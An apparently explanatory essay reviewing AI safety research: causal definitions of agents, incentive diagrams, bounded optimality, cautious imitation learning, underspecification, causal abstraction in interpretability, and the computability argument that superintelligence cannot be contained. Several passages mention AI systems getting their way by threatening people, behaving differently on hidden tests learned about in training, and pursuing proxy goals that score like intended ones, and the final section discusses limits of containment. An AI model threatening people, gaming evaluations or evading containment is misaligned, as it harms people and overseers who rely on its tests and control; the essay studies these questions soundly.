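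*Discovering agents*, also co-written by Everitt, shows that this conclusion depends on how engineers obtain the user model. If they train it on past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the data, then the model's predictions, and finally the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram does not show this chain of effects because it runs between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive diagrams are trustworthy only when no mechanism depends on another, except for the agents' decision rules. This condition also limits several earlier papers that used such diagrams to assess safety.

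The same analysis applies to an agent whose choices a human can override. The agent's best decision rule generally depends on how the overriding works, so an arrow runs from the override mechanism to the decision rule. An analyst who assumed that oversight only corrects the agent's actions, without changing what the agent learns to choose, would miss this arrow.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The table gives an example of what can go wrong when each assumption fails.

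| Assumption | Possible error without it |
|---|---|
| Each connected group of decisions and utilities is one agent, and every agent has at least one of each | Two agents merge, or one disappears |
| Every agent makes its best choice in every situation, after any change | A creature of habit looks like the rock |
| An agent with equally good options always breaks the tie in the same way | An agent that switches for no reason fails the second test |
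| Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows | Something that is not a decision receives the label |
| The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way | Some arrows remain hidden |

The paper treats the first assumption as the most restrictive and gives two cases that break it. One is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a robot helping a person whose preferences it cannot see. The person and the robot have the same utility, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. An analyst could not use the resulting diagram to ask whether the robot might act against the person.

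In the other case, a red agent's decision affects a blue agent's utility but not its own, while the blue agent's decision affects the utilities of both. The red agent can still benefit from its choice of policy if the blue agent responds to that policy, as people do to threats and promises. The procedure labels the red agent's decision and utility as chance variables, because the theorem assumes that agents do not plan in this way. This is a serious gap for safety analysis, since a system that got its way by threatening people would be among the most important to detect.

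The fourth assumption, that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, is close to the definition itself, since the procedure uses such adaptation to recognise a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure works for ideal agents that fit the definition, but not that the definition fits everything people would call an agent. The paper also gives weaker conditions under which the procedure finds every real decision but may add false ones. These conditions are that the agent cares enough about a utility in the model, or about a step towards it, to adapt, and that the experimenter can change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to.

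### When several agents adapt to one another

The mechanisms come from a framework that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) set out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, also in AIJ. With several agents, the effect of a change depends on which of them know about it before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues call a change "pre-policy" if the agents can adapt to it and "post-policy" if it comes too late for them to adapt.

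Their main example is a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system is given information about the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

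A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. This game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium.

| Worker | Hiring system | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Hires non-graduates, and may treat a graduate in any way | 5 |
| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires all graduates and 80% of non-graduates | 4 |
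| Always goes | Hires graduates, and would hire a non-graduate at most 60% of the time | 3.5 |

In the second equilibrium, one-third of non-graduates are hard-working, so hiring a non-graduate is worth (1/3) × 3 − (2/3) × 2 = −1/3 to the firm on average. Rejecting one is also worth −1/3, so the hiring system does equally well either way. So does a hard worker, who gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by not going.

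Now suppose the government forces the worker to go to university. If the firm knows this before it sets its hiring policy, it knows that a degree carries no information about temperament. Hiring a graduate is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the system hires graduates. The worker gets 5 minus an average university cost of 1.5, which is 3.5.

If the firm doesn't know, its system keeps the old policy. In the second and third equilibria, the firm hires graduates, so the worker still gets 3.5. In the first equilibrium, the firm never expected to see a graduate, so it could hire one with any probability h, and the worker gets 5h − 1.5. Hammond and colleagues give only −1.5 and 3.5 as the possible payoffs, but their description of the equilibrium also allows every value in between.

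In the graph, the pre-policy change intervenes on the worker's decision rule, and its effect passes along an arrow to the hiring system's rule. The post-policy change intervenes on the decision itself, so it does not change the hiring system's rule. This difference also matters for tests of AI systems, because a hidden test inserted after training is a post-policy change, and a system might behave differently if it had learned about the test during training.

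The framework also handles counterfactual questions, such as how a worker who didn't go to university would have done by going. In the second equilibrium, staying away is evidence of laziness, and two-thirds of the workers who do so are lazy. Going would have subtracted an average of 5/3 from their payoff, leaving about 3.33. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, but by their own account of the game, 3.5 is correct only in the first equilibrium, and only if the hiring system would have hired a graduate.

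They also apply the method to a British proposal to stop home insurers charging renewing customers more than new ones. In their model, the ban leaves customers about £29 worse off on average, although the regulator expected them to gain. This result is unreliable because the prices they report after the ban are not an equilibrium. One firm charges £288 and the other £250, and switching insurer costs a customer £38, so customers of the more expensive firm who are willing to switch would save nothing by doing so. If they leave, the more expensive firm would do better to charge £287 and keep them. If they stay, the cheaper firm could raise its price without losing anyone.

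### The best program a machine can run

Discovering an agent by its best responses assumes that it can compute them. The framework of Hammond and colleagues can also represent agents that settle for a good enough policy, but two older journal papers deal directly with limited computing power. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a theory of bounded optimality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (JAIR, 1995), and Russell argued for it as a definition of intelligence in *Rationality and Intelligence* (AIJ, 1997).

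A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

best program = arg max over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the average utility that program l achieves on M in environment E. The definition is based on the program's overall results, including any utility lost to the time it spends thinking, and does not require each decision to be the best one.

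Suppose a delivery robot can plan exactly, which takes 40 seconds and finds a 60-second route, or use a rule of thumb, which takes 1 second and finds an 80-second route. The robot delivers the parcel after 81 seconds with the rule of thumb and 100 seconds with exact planning, so the rule of thumb is the better program. On a computer ten times as fast, exact planning takes 4 seconds and becomes the better program, with a total of 64 seconds compared with about 80 for the rule of thumb.

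Finding the best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, once problems are hard enough, running it on a machine faster by some constant factor gives results at least as good as any other program gives on the original machine.

Bounded optimality can explain why a real agent might fail the test in *Discovering agents*. A robot that relies on a rule of thumb may keep its policy after a small change in the world because the gain from a better policy would not justify the computation needed to find it. But the theory starts with an agent, an environment and a utility function, so it doesn't help decide whether a system is an agent or what its goals are.

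### Who chooses the variables

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a utility variable is missing, the procedure labels its direct causes as utilities instead. For example, if the mouse model left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its goal. An analyst using that diagram would expect the mouse to keep going to the right even after the cheese had moved to the left. With an AI system, the same omission would lead the analyst to mistake a means for the system's final goal.

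The paper's example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits the readings, the designer's goal becomes producing a certain thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find each version reasonable in its context, but this means the experiments alone cannot determine what the agent wants.

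Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, raised a deeper objection in a comment on Kenton's forum post. To apply the definition to a physical system, one must first decide which parts are mechanisms and which of those mechanisms count as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because of a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to explain how to do it.

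Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division. He pointed to an appendix that derives the division for a repeated game, where the mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next. This works for a mouse in a grid or a program in a simulator, where the rounds are clear, but it helps much less with a company or a person, whose circumstances never repeat exactly.

He answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of thermostats. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learner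 together with its training as an agent, but generally not the finished policy alone, because it no longer adapts.

That answer is consistent, but it makes the definition very broad. Almost every manufactured or evolved object comes from a process that would have made it differently in a different world. Safety analysts usually want to know whether a system they are about to release will adapt by itself. A language model can do this even with fixed weights, for example by changing its plan when it reads that a tool works differently. Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without another round of evolution, design or training, but said his ideas about them were only half developed.

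The experiments are also difficult to carry out. They treat the system as a black box, unlike causal methods for reading a neural network's internal computations. The experimenter has to change how the world works and let the system adapt. If the system learns only in training, each change may require a new training run. To test a recommender system, the experimenter would have to change how people form opinions.

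Asked about the algorithm's running time, Kenton estimated that it would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test does grow at that rate, but the algorithm as written may have to try every setting of the other variables for each pair. Twenty binary variables, including mechanisms, make 380 ordered pairs, with up to 262,144 settings per pair. Kenton suggested merging variables to reduce the work. He expected that this would seldom change whether the procedure found any agent, though it could change how many it found, but he had no results to show this.

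Everitt replied to the practical worries by saying that the main value of this research is conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". His reply gives up much of the paper's promised practical value, since the abstract includes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. DeepMind's summary, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), also presents the algorithms as an experimental process that can help assess whether a system contains an agent.

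But the examples support the more modest claim. The researchers could find the flaw in the recommender diagram without an experiment, by asking what would happen to the user model if people reacted differently. The definition gave them a reason to ask that question.

### Measuring agency and extracting world models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, proves that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof uses an algorithm that recovers the model from the agent's choices. The algorithm mixes two interventions and finds the mixture at which the best decision changes.

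Suppose going left always pays 0.2. Going right pays nothing in condition A, and in condition B it pays 1 with an unknown probability θ. If condition B holds with probability m, going right is worth mθ on average, so a good agent switches from left to right when mθ reaches 0.2. An experimenter who sees the switch at m = 0.25 can infer that the agent treats θ as 0.8. To use this method, the experimenter must know the agent's utility function, which is one of the things *Discovering agents* set out to find.

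Richens, Everitt and two colleagues extended the argument in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. Both theorems apply to agents that are already very capable, so they do not help decide borderline cases such as the thermostat.

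Other work replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues first estimated a model's abilities from subtasks, then measured how fully it used them on a larger task. Most models fell short of what they could have done, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. This experiment is more practical than changing the world and retraining the system, but it measures how hard a model pursues a goal the experimenter has given it and cannot reveal a goal that nobody intended.

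The dependence on the modeller's choices remains. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no better definition will remove it, because whether a system is an agent can be judged only relative to a frame of reference. They examine properties that philosophers and biologists consider essential to agency, such as having a boundary and being the source of one's own actions, and argue that each depends on the frame. If they are right, the three thermometer diagrams do not contradict one another, and anyone who calls a system an agent in a safety analysis should also specify where they draw the system's boundary and which variables they include.

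## What learning theory can guarantee about a trained system

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can infer from data, deals with how a system will behave after release in situations that its training did not cover. A developer can't predict that behavior just from knowing whether the system is an agent. JMLR is one of the journals that publish learning theory.

Imitation learning looks like the easiest case for a guarantee. The program learns to act as a demonstrator, usually a person, would. It needs neither a reward nor the cost function that constrained learning depends on, so nobody has to list the possible harms in advance.

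The weakness of copying a demonstrator is that errors accumulate, as they did in García and Fernández's first copy of a helicopter controller. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a copy errs at a rate ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, it makes at most T²ε errors when it runs by itself for T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 50 steps, that allows 2.5 errors, compared with 0.05 if the copy met only the demonstrator's situations.

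Ross and Bagnell's result assumes that the world restarts after every run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) say in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that all earlier formal work on imitation made the same assumption. Their imitator learns while it acts in a world that never restarts, and it can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

### Asking when the models disagree

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight for how plausible it is, and the weights add up to 1. At every step the imitator does the following:

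1. It ranks the models by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designer chooses α, a small number.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.
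4. If the demonstrator chose, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model had given to that choice, then rescales the weights.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork in a corridor while it is still considering two models of the demonstrator. Model A assigns a probability of 0.7 to the demonstrator going left and 0.3 to going right, while model B assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The robot goes left on its own with probability 0.6, goes right on its own with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If both models assigned the same probabilities, it would never ask. If one assigned probability 1 to left and the other assigned probability 1 to right, it would always ask.

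If model A is correct, a demonstrator who is asked goes right with probability 0.3. The robot therefore goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, slightly more often than the demonstrator would. In general, as long as the robot keeps the true model, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, where θ is the probability of asking, so the robot never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes.

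If the two models start with equal weights and α is 0.01, the robot drops model B when its weight falls below 1%. The demonstrator's answers favour A only slightly, so dropping B takes a little over 200 answers on average. At one question every ten steps, that is more than 2,000 steps, after which the robot acts alone.

### What the bounds are worth

Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

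E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the true model's weight at the start. An endless sum of cubes can stay finite only if the probabilities shrink, so questions become rare, although they need not stop altogether.

The probability that the imitator always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α/w. For the robot at the fork, that is at least 1 − 0.01/0.5, or 98%. With probability at most 2%, a run of misleading answers makes the robot drop model A. It then has only one model left, so no disagreement between models can prompt it to ask again, and it never discovers the mistake.

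The main theorem is about unlikely events. Let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. For very small p, the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the true model stays on the kept list, is at most roughly

t² · s / (log 1/p)³

where s is the right-hand side of the limit on asking. This approaches zero as p does. The theorem assumes that the world, and the demonstrator, react in the same way to an action whoever chose it.

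The theorem covers every event, including harms that nobody has thought of, which methods that rely on a written measure of harm can't do. It also doesn't require a limit on how bad an event can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that earlier guarantees, which limit the average of a bounded loss, overlook that people tolerate bad events that happen one time in ten but keep devastating ones very rare. Raising the chance of an event from 1% to 2% is therefore much less worrying than raising it from one in a billion to 1%.

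But these bounds are very weak. At the fork, the limit on the sum of cubes is 2 × 1,000,000 × 60, or 120 million. At a one-in-ten chance of asking, that permits about 12 billion questions, although the robot needs only a few hundred. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on unlikely events falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than about 1 in 10^21,000, so the theorem is informative only about things the demonstrator would essentially never do. Dividing α by ten reduces the chance of losing the true model to 0.2%, but makes the limit on the sum of cubes a thousand times larger.

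The algorithm did far better than its bounds in a small simulation. The demonstrator was a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quit if the choices clearly stopped matching that client's taste. The imitator began with 531,441 models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this simulation is about 2 × 10^50, so the proof does not explain the result. The simulation was also easy in one respect, because the imitator's models included the true demonstrator.

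### A demonstrator who is not on the list

All the guarantees assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models, which Cohen and colleagues say is infeasible in many contexts. Suppose the demonstrator never turns right when the floor is wet, and neither model A nor model B takes wet floors into account. The robot still goes right on a wet floor with probability 0.3, and it asks no more often than usual. The method treats disagreement among its models as the sign of ignorance, so it cannot detect a mistake they all share.

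One answer is to make the list enormous, and Cohen and colleagues show that it can even be infinite, provided the models can be numbered. It could contain every program that chooses actions in time proportional to the length of its input. This time limit keeps the imitator computable, meaning a computer could in principle carry out its calculations.

This limit on asking is far too large to be practical. In this scheme, each extra bit of a program halves its starting weight. Because α has to be smaller than the true model's starting weight, w, the limit grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. If the shortest program that describes the demonstrator has 1,000 bits, about as much text as a short sentence, the limit is above 10^1,200. The designer also has to set α without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on estimating it.

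They suggest watching the demonstrator for a while before the imitator takes over. If many of the wrong models make clearly different predictions early on, the true model's weight rises quickly and the bounds improve. They also think it plausible that a close approximation to the demonstrator would be enough to keep bad events unlikely, but they don't prove this. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) focuses on the case where the true demonstrator is not among the candidates. Its algorithms aim for low regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best candidate in hindsight. Low regret is a weaker assurance, because average performance can be good even if a disaster becomes more likely.

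Like a cost learned from demonstrations, an imitator is also only as safe as the people it copies.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Most developers, who have neither a list of models nor a demonstrator to consult, train a model, test it on held-out data (examples set aside from the training set), and release it if it scores well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed how little a good score can establish about a model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that score equally well on the test.

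Suppose the delivery robot has to recognise stairs from camera images, and its engineers collect photographs in a building where almost every staircase has a yellow strip on the top step. One network learns to detect the drop in the floor, and another learns to detect the strip. If 2 of 1,000 held-out photographs of stairs show no strip, the second network scores only 0.2 percentage points lower than the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an office without yellow strips, the second network would miss every staircase.

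Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of unsuitable training data. If somebody had labelled every yellow strip in the photographs as a staircase, the network that detected strips would score best, and the procedure would reliably produce the wrong model. With underspecification, the procedure can produce a good model, but the developer cannot tell from the test whether it has.

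D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. According to the 2020 preprint, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of those images. The ordinary test results would have given a developer no reason to prefer one copy over another, although some were noticeably more accurate on pixelated images.

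Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for general readers, describes such differences as orders of magnitude. The ratio for pixelation is 24, a little over one order of magnitude. The effect was weaker in some other image tests.

Few systems have to classify pixelated photographs, but D'Amour and colleagues also found consequences of underspecification in medical imaging, language processing, genomics, and predictions of clinical risk from health records. Hospitals have good reason to use a model on patients who differ from those in the training data. A sceptic could still object that researchers who try enough strange tests will eventually find one on which the copies differ, and this is harder to dismiss. The results establish that the problem exists in many fields, but the size of the effect in one test is a poor guide to its size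 in another.

The ImageNet figures are also dated. A laboratory can train ResNet-50 fifty times at modest cost, but hardly anyone could afford to do that with the largest models of 2026. Companies also test those models on much more than held-out training data. The reasoning still applies to anything the extra tests don't cover. It matters for alignment because a model that pursues the intended goal can get the same score as one that pursues something usually correlated with it.

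In *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues (2022) trained several models under a constraint that forced each to rely on different features of the data. Ordinary training had missed most of these features. The number of models that can be trained this way measures how underspecified the task is, and combining the best features improved performance on data from outside the training domain. But they conclude that test performance within the training domain cannot identify the best model for another domain without additional assumptions.

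The fifty networks could serve as a rough version of the imitator's list, with the system asking for help whenever they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which a group of imitators deferred to the demonstrator when they disagreed enough with one another, which made the system more robust. The weakness is the same as on the wet floor. If all fifty networks had learned to look for the yellow strip, they would agree at the top of an unmarked staircase, so the system would not ask for help.

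### When an algorithm describes a network

If two models get the same score, a developer can try to find out how each one works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a neural network's internal calculations into an algorithm that people can understand. Anyone with the network can read every number in it, but it is hard to show that a simple description of those numbers is true and not merely plausible.

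In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out a general theory of what makes such a description faithful. They note that the term "mechanistic interpretability" often signals that someone belongs to a culture within the alignment community, but they use it more narrowly to mean the causal analysis of a network's internal mechanisms. The preprint lists a grant from Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund Grace's surveys.

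The theory treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, like those in the causal definitions of agents. A researcher first assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm and ignores any neurons left over. The researcher then specifies how to translate the values of each group into a value of its variable. Write τ for the translation of a complete state of the network, and ω for the translation of an intervention that fixes some of its values. The algorithm is a faithful summary, or "constructive abstraction", if for every permitted intervention i

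τ(result of i in the network) = result of ω(i) in the algorithm

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some internal values with the ones a second input, the source, would have produced. If the algorithm is a faithful summary of the network, making the same exchange in the algorithm gives the same answer.

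Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c, and the hypothesis is that it first finds the sum S = a + b and then multiplies S by c. The base input is a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, which gives an answer of 9, and the source input is a = 4, b = 5, c = 7. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's sum of 3 with the source's sum of 9 should change the base's answer to 9 × 3 = 27.

The table shows what happens in two networks that give the correct answer for every input.

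| Network | Two internal values | Base | Source | Answer after replacing the first value | Answer after replacing the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds first | a + b and c | 3, 3 | 9, 7 | 27 | 21 |
| Multiplies first | a × c and b × c | 3, 6 | 28, 35 | 34 | 38 |

The first network gives 27 when the researcher replaces the value that should contain the sum. The second never gives 27, and replacing both of its values gives 63, so the hypothesis is false for that network. Testing ordinary inputs and outputs could not have shown this, because the two networks always give the same answers.

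A third network could spread the sum over two neurons. Let h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, with the output (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which also equals (a + b) × c. On the base, h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 0. On the source, they are 16 and 2. Replacing only h₁ with its source value gives an output of 64, and replacing only h₂ gives 8. But the sum can still be recovered as (h₁ + h₂)/2, and c as (h₁ − h₂)/2. If the researcher changes the sum to 9, leaves c at 3 and converts back, h₁ becomes 12 and h₂ becomes 6, and the output is (144 − 36)/4 = 27.

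Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. It is important because single neurons in real networks often take part in representing several concepts. An earlier method, distributed alignment search, learns the necessary change of coordinates from data, in the form of a rotation. (The "alignment" in its name is the matching of neurons to variables, not the alignment of AI with human intentions.)

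### An example that fails its own test

Geiger and colleagues also give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three neurons compute x − y, y − x and x + y, replacing any negative result with zero, and the network outputs half their sum. If x is 7 and y is 4, the neurons' values are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. The proposed summary treats the first two neurons as representing whether x is at least as large as y. It then outputs x if so and y otherwise.

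That summary gives the correct output for every pair of numbers. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction, but it fails an interchange intervention. With 9 and 4 as the source, the first two neurons are 5 and 0. Inserting them into the run on 7 and 4 makes the output (5 + 0 + 11)/2 = 8. The answer to the yes-or-no question is "yes" for both pairs, so the algorithm still gives 7. The network uses the size of the difference, which the summary omits. Even experts in the theory can easily mistake a correct description of a network's outputs for a description of how it works.

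Geiger and colleagues' main example passes the test. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results, and they built a small network by hand to work this way. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so exchanging both intermediate results at once, each from its own source input, alone gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. They report that the network and the algorithm agreed in every case they defined. When they trained a network on the same task, the algorithm was not apparent from its weights, but distributed alignment search found a rotation under which the algorithm fitted.

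Large networks seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly, so the theory also includes measures of partial agreement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Other measures take the size of the error into account. Suppose someone summarises addition by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 and 15, the summary adds 10 and 10 to get 20, while the true sum of 32 rounds down to 30. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input and a rougher one for others.

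### Translations that do the work themselves

Geiger and colleagues do not restrict the change of coordinates to rotations. They think it too restrictive to assume, as many interpretability researchers do, that networks store concepts along straight directions, and they cite evidence of networks that store them in other ways. They treat each choice of coordinates as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

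Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this freedom can make the experiments meaningless. They proved that a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that no two inputs give the network the same internal values.

For example, suppose the first layer of one of the arithmetic networks only copies a, b and c, and later layers do all the calculation. A researcher may describe the first layer by the coordinates a + b, b and c. If the researcher takes a + b = 9 from the source and leaves b at 2 and c at 3, a becomes 7. The network then outputs (7 + 2) × 3 = 27, as it would if the first layer had computed a + b.

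Another researcher can describe the same layer by a × c, b × c and c, as long as c is not zero. If this researcher takes a × c = 28 from the source and leaves b × c at 6, that sets a to 28/3, and the network outputs 28 + 6 = 34, as it would if the layer had multiplied first. The arithmetic was in the researchers' translations, and the layer itself neither added nor multiplied.

Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. With complicated translations, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on the shapes task using untrained networks with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Untrained models matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy, although they could not do the task.

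The simplest defence is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that this prevents their result, and in the example it rules out the second description of the copying layer but not the first. However, interpretability researchers then have to make an assumption about how networks store information, and would miss anything stored differently. Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the translation may therefore reveal something about what a network has learned, but they know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

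This objection shows that the definition of a faithful summary is incomplete rather than wrong. A claim that a network implements an algorithm means little unless the researcher specifies a limit on the translations they were willing to try. Most published studies use linear translations, so the problem affects them less than it affects the general theory.

A LessWrong post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives an example of a different difficulty. A network has two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, and a simple model counts as a valid abstraction of it. If the inputs were 1 and 0, the simple model would make the wrong prediction. The post argues that this matters even if the model is valid for the inputs it was meant to cover, because the purpose of interpretability is to understand how a network computes, so that people can predict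 what it will do in cases they haven't tried.

The post's example is a small case of underspecification in the explanation of a network rather than the network itself. A network that looks for yellow strips and one that looks for a drop in the floor would both fit the summary "detects stairs" if the researcher intervened only with photographs from the original building. To tell them apart, the researcher would need a photograph of a staircase without a strip, or of a strip without a staircase.

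## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Tests of a trained system cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Developers would be better off with a program that could examine any other program before it ran and determine whether it would ever do harm. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that nobody can write such a program. They conclude that "total containment" of a superintelligent machine is impossible, and many news outlets reported that people could never control one. The proof is correct, but the conclusion about superintelligence depends on a further assumption, and the news outlets claimed more than the paper did.

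### Superintelligence, harm and containment

The paper takes its informal idea of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the term for something smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Formally, the paper defines a superintelligent machine as one with a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to the output R(D). R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program on any input.

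This definition doesn't require intelligence. A laptop that controls a motor would satisfy it, except that its memory is limited. If the argument shows that a superintelligence is uncontainable, it shows the same about the laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues partly recognise this, observing that people run billions of programs with no proof that a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and still feel safe "for all practical purposes".

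The proof does not define harm. It needs only one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and finishes in a finite time. The result would therefore hold even if alignment researchers had agreed on a perfect definition of harm.

In the paper, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The formal definition is stricter and requires the strategy to block exactly those runs that would do harm. A sealed box that never let the machine do anything would not count as containment, since it would also block harmless actions. The definition is meant to exclude this solution because it would give up all the benefits of having the machine.

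### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the question of whether a given program will eventually halt on a given input is undecidable.

Running a program does not always show whether it will halt, because a program that is still going after a year might stop a minute later. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, implies that the program will never halt. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when the JAIR paper appeared, so nobody knew whether this very short program would halt.

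No algorithm can always correctly predict whether a program halts. Suppose a checker H could. A programmer could then use H to write a program C, which takes the text of any program P and runs H to predict whether P would halt if given its own text as input. If H predicts that P would halt, C runs forever. Otherwise, C halts at once. When C runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about C, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

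Another checker might be right about C, but the programmer could use that checker to build a different program that it gets wrong. The programmer could do this with any checker, although no single program would make them all fail.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm with a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and does two things:

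1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans().

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if T halts on I, since otherwise it never reaches HarmHumans(). A perfect harm-checker could then determine whether any T halts on any I, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

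For example, an engineer could program a delivery robot to look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and, if it finds one, to drive into the nearest person. To decide whether this robot is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

The paper's abstract adds that strict containment requires simulating the machine. This claim is not true in general, and the proof doesn't depend on it. Gordon proved that deleting an action from a rover's plan cannot break certain safety properties, so we can know they still hold without running the new plan.

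The theorem is about all programs taken together. To apply it to a superintelligence, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" assumes that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine could run, and that R's programming language contains HarmHumans(). These assumptions are not quite enough to make the theorem apply. Suppose the delivery robot lets customers run any program on its computer, and a green lamp lights up when the program finishes. The wheels have their own fixed software, which ignores the lamp. This robot can run any program, so no algorithm could always predict whether the lamp will light up. But we can easily predict that no customer's program will send the robot down the stairs.

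If an engineer connected the lamp to the wheels so that the robot drove at the stairs whenever a program finished, nobody could write a checker that was right about every customer's program. The argument therefore requires a machine that will run any program it is given, with the result determining whether the machine does harm.

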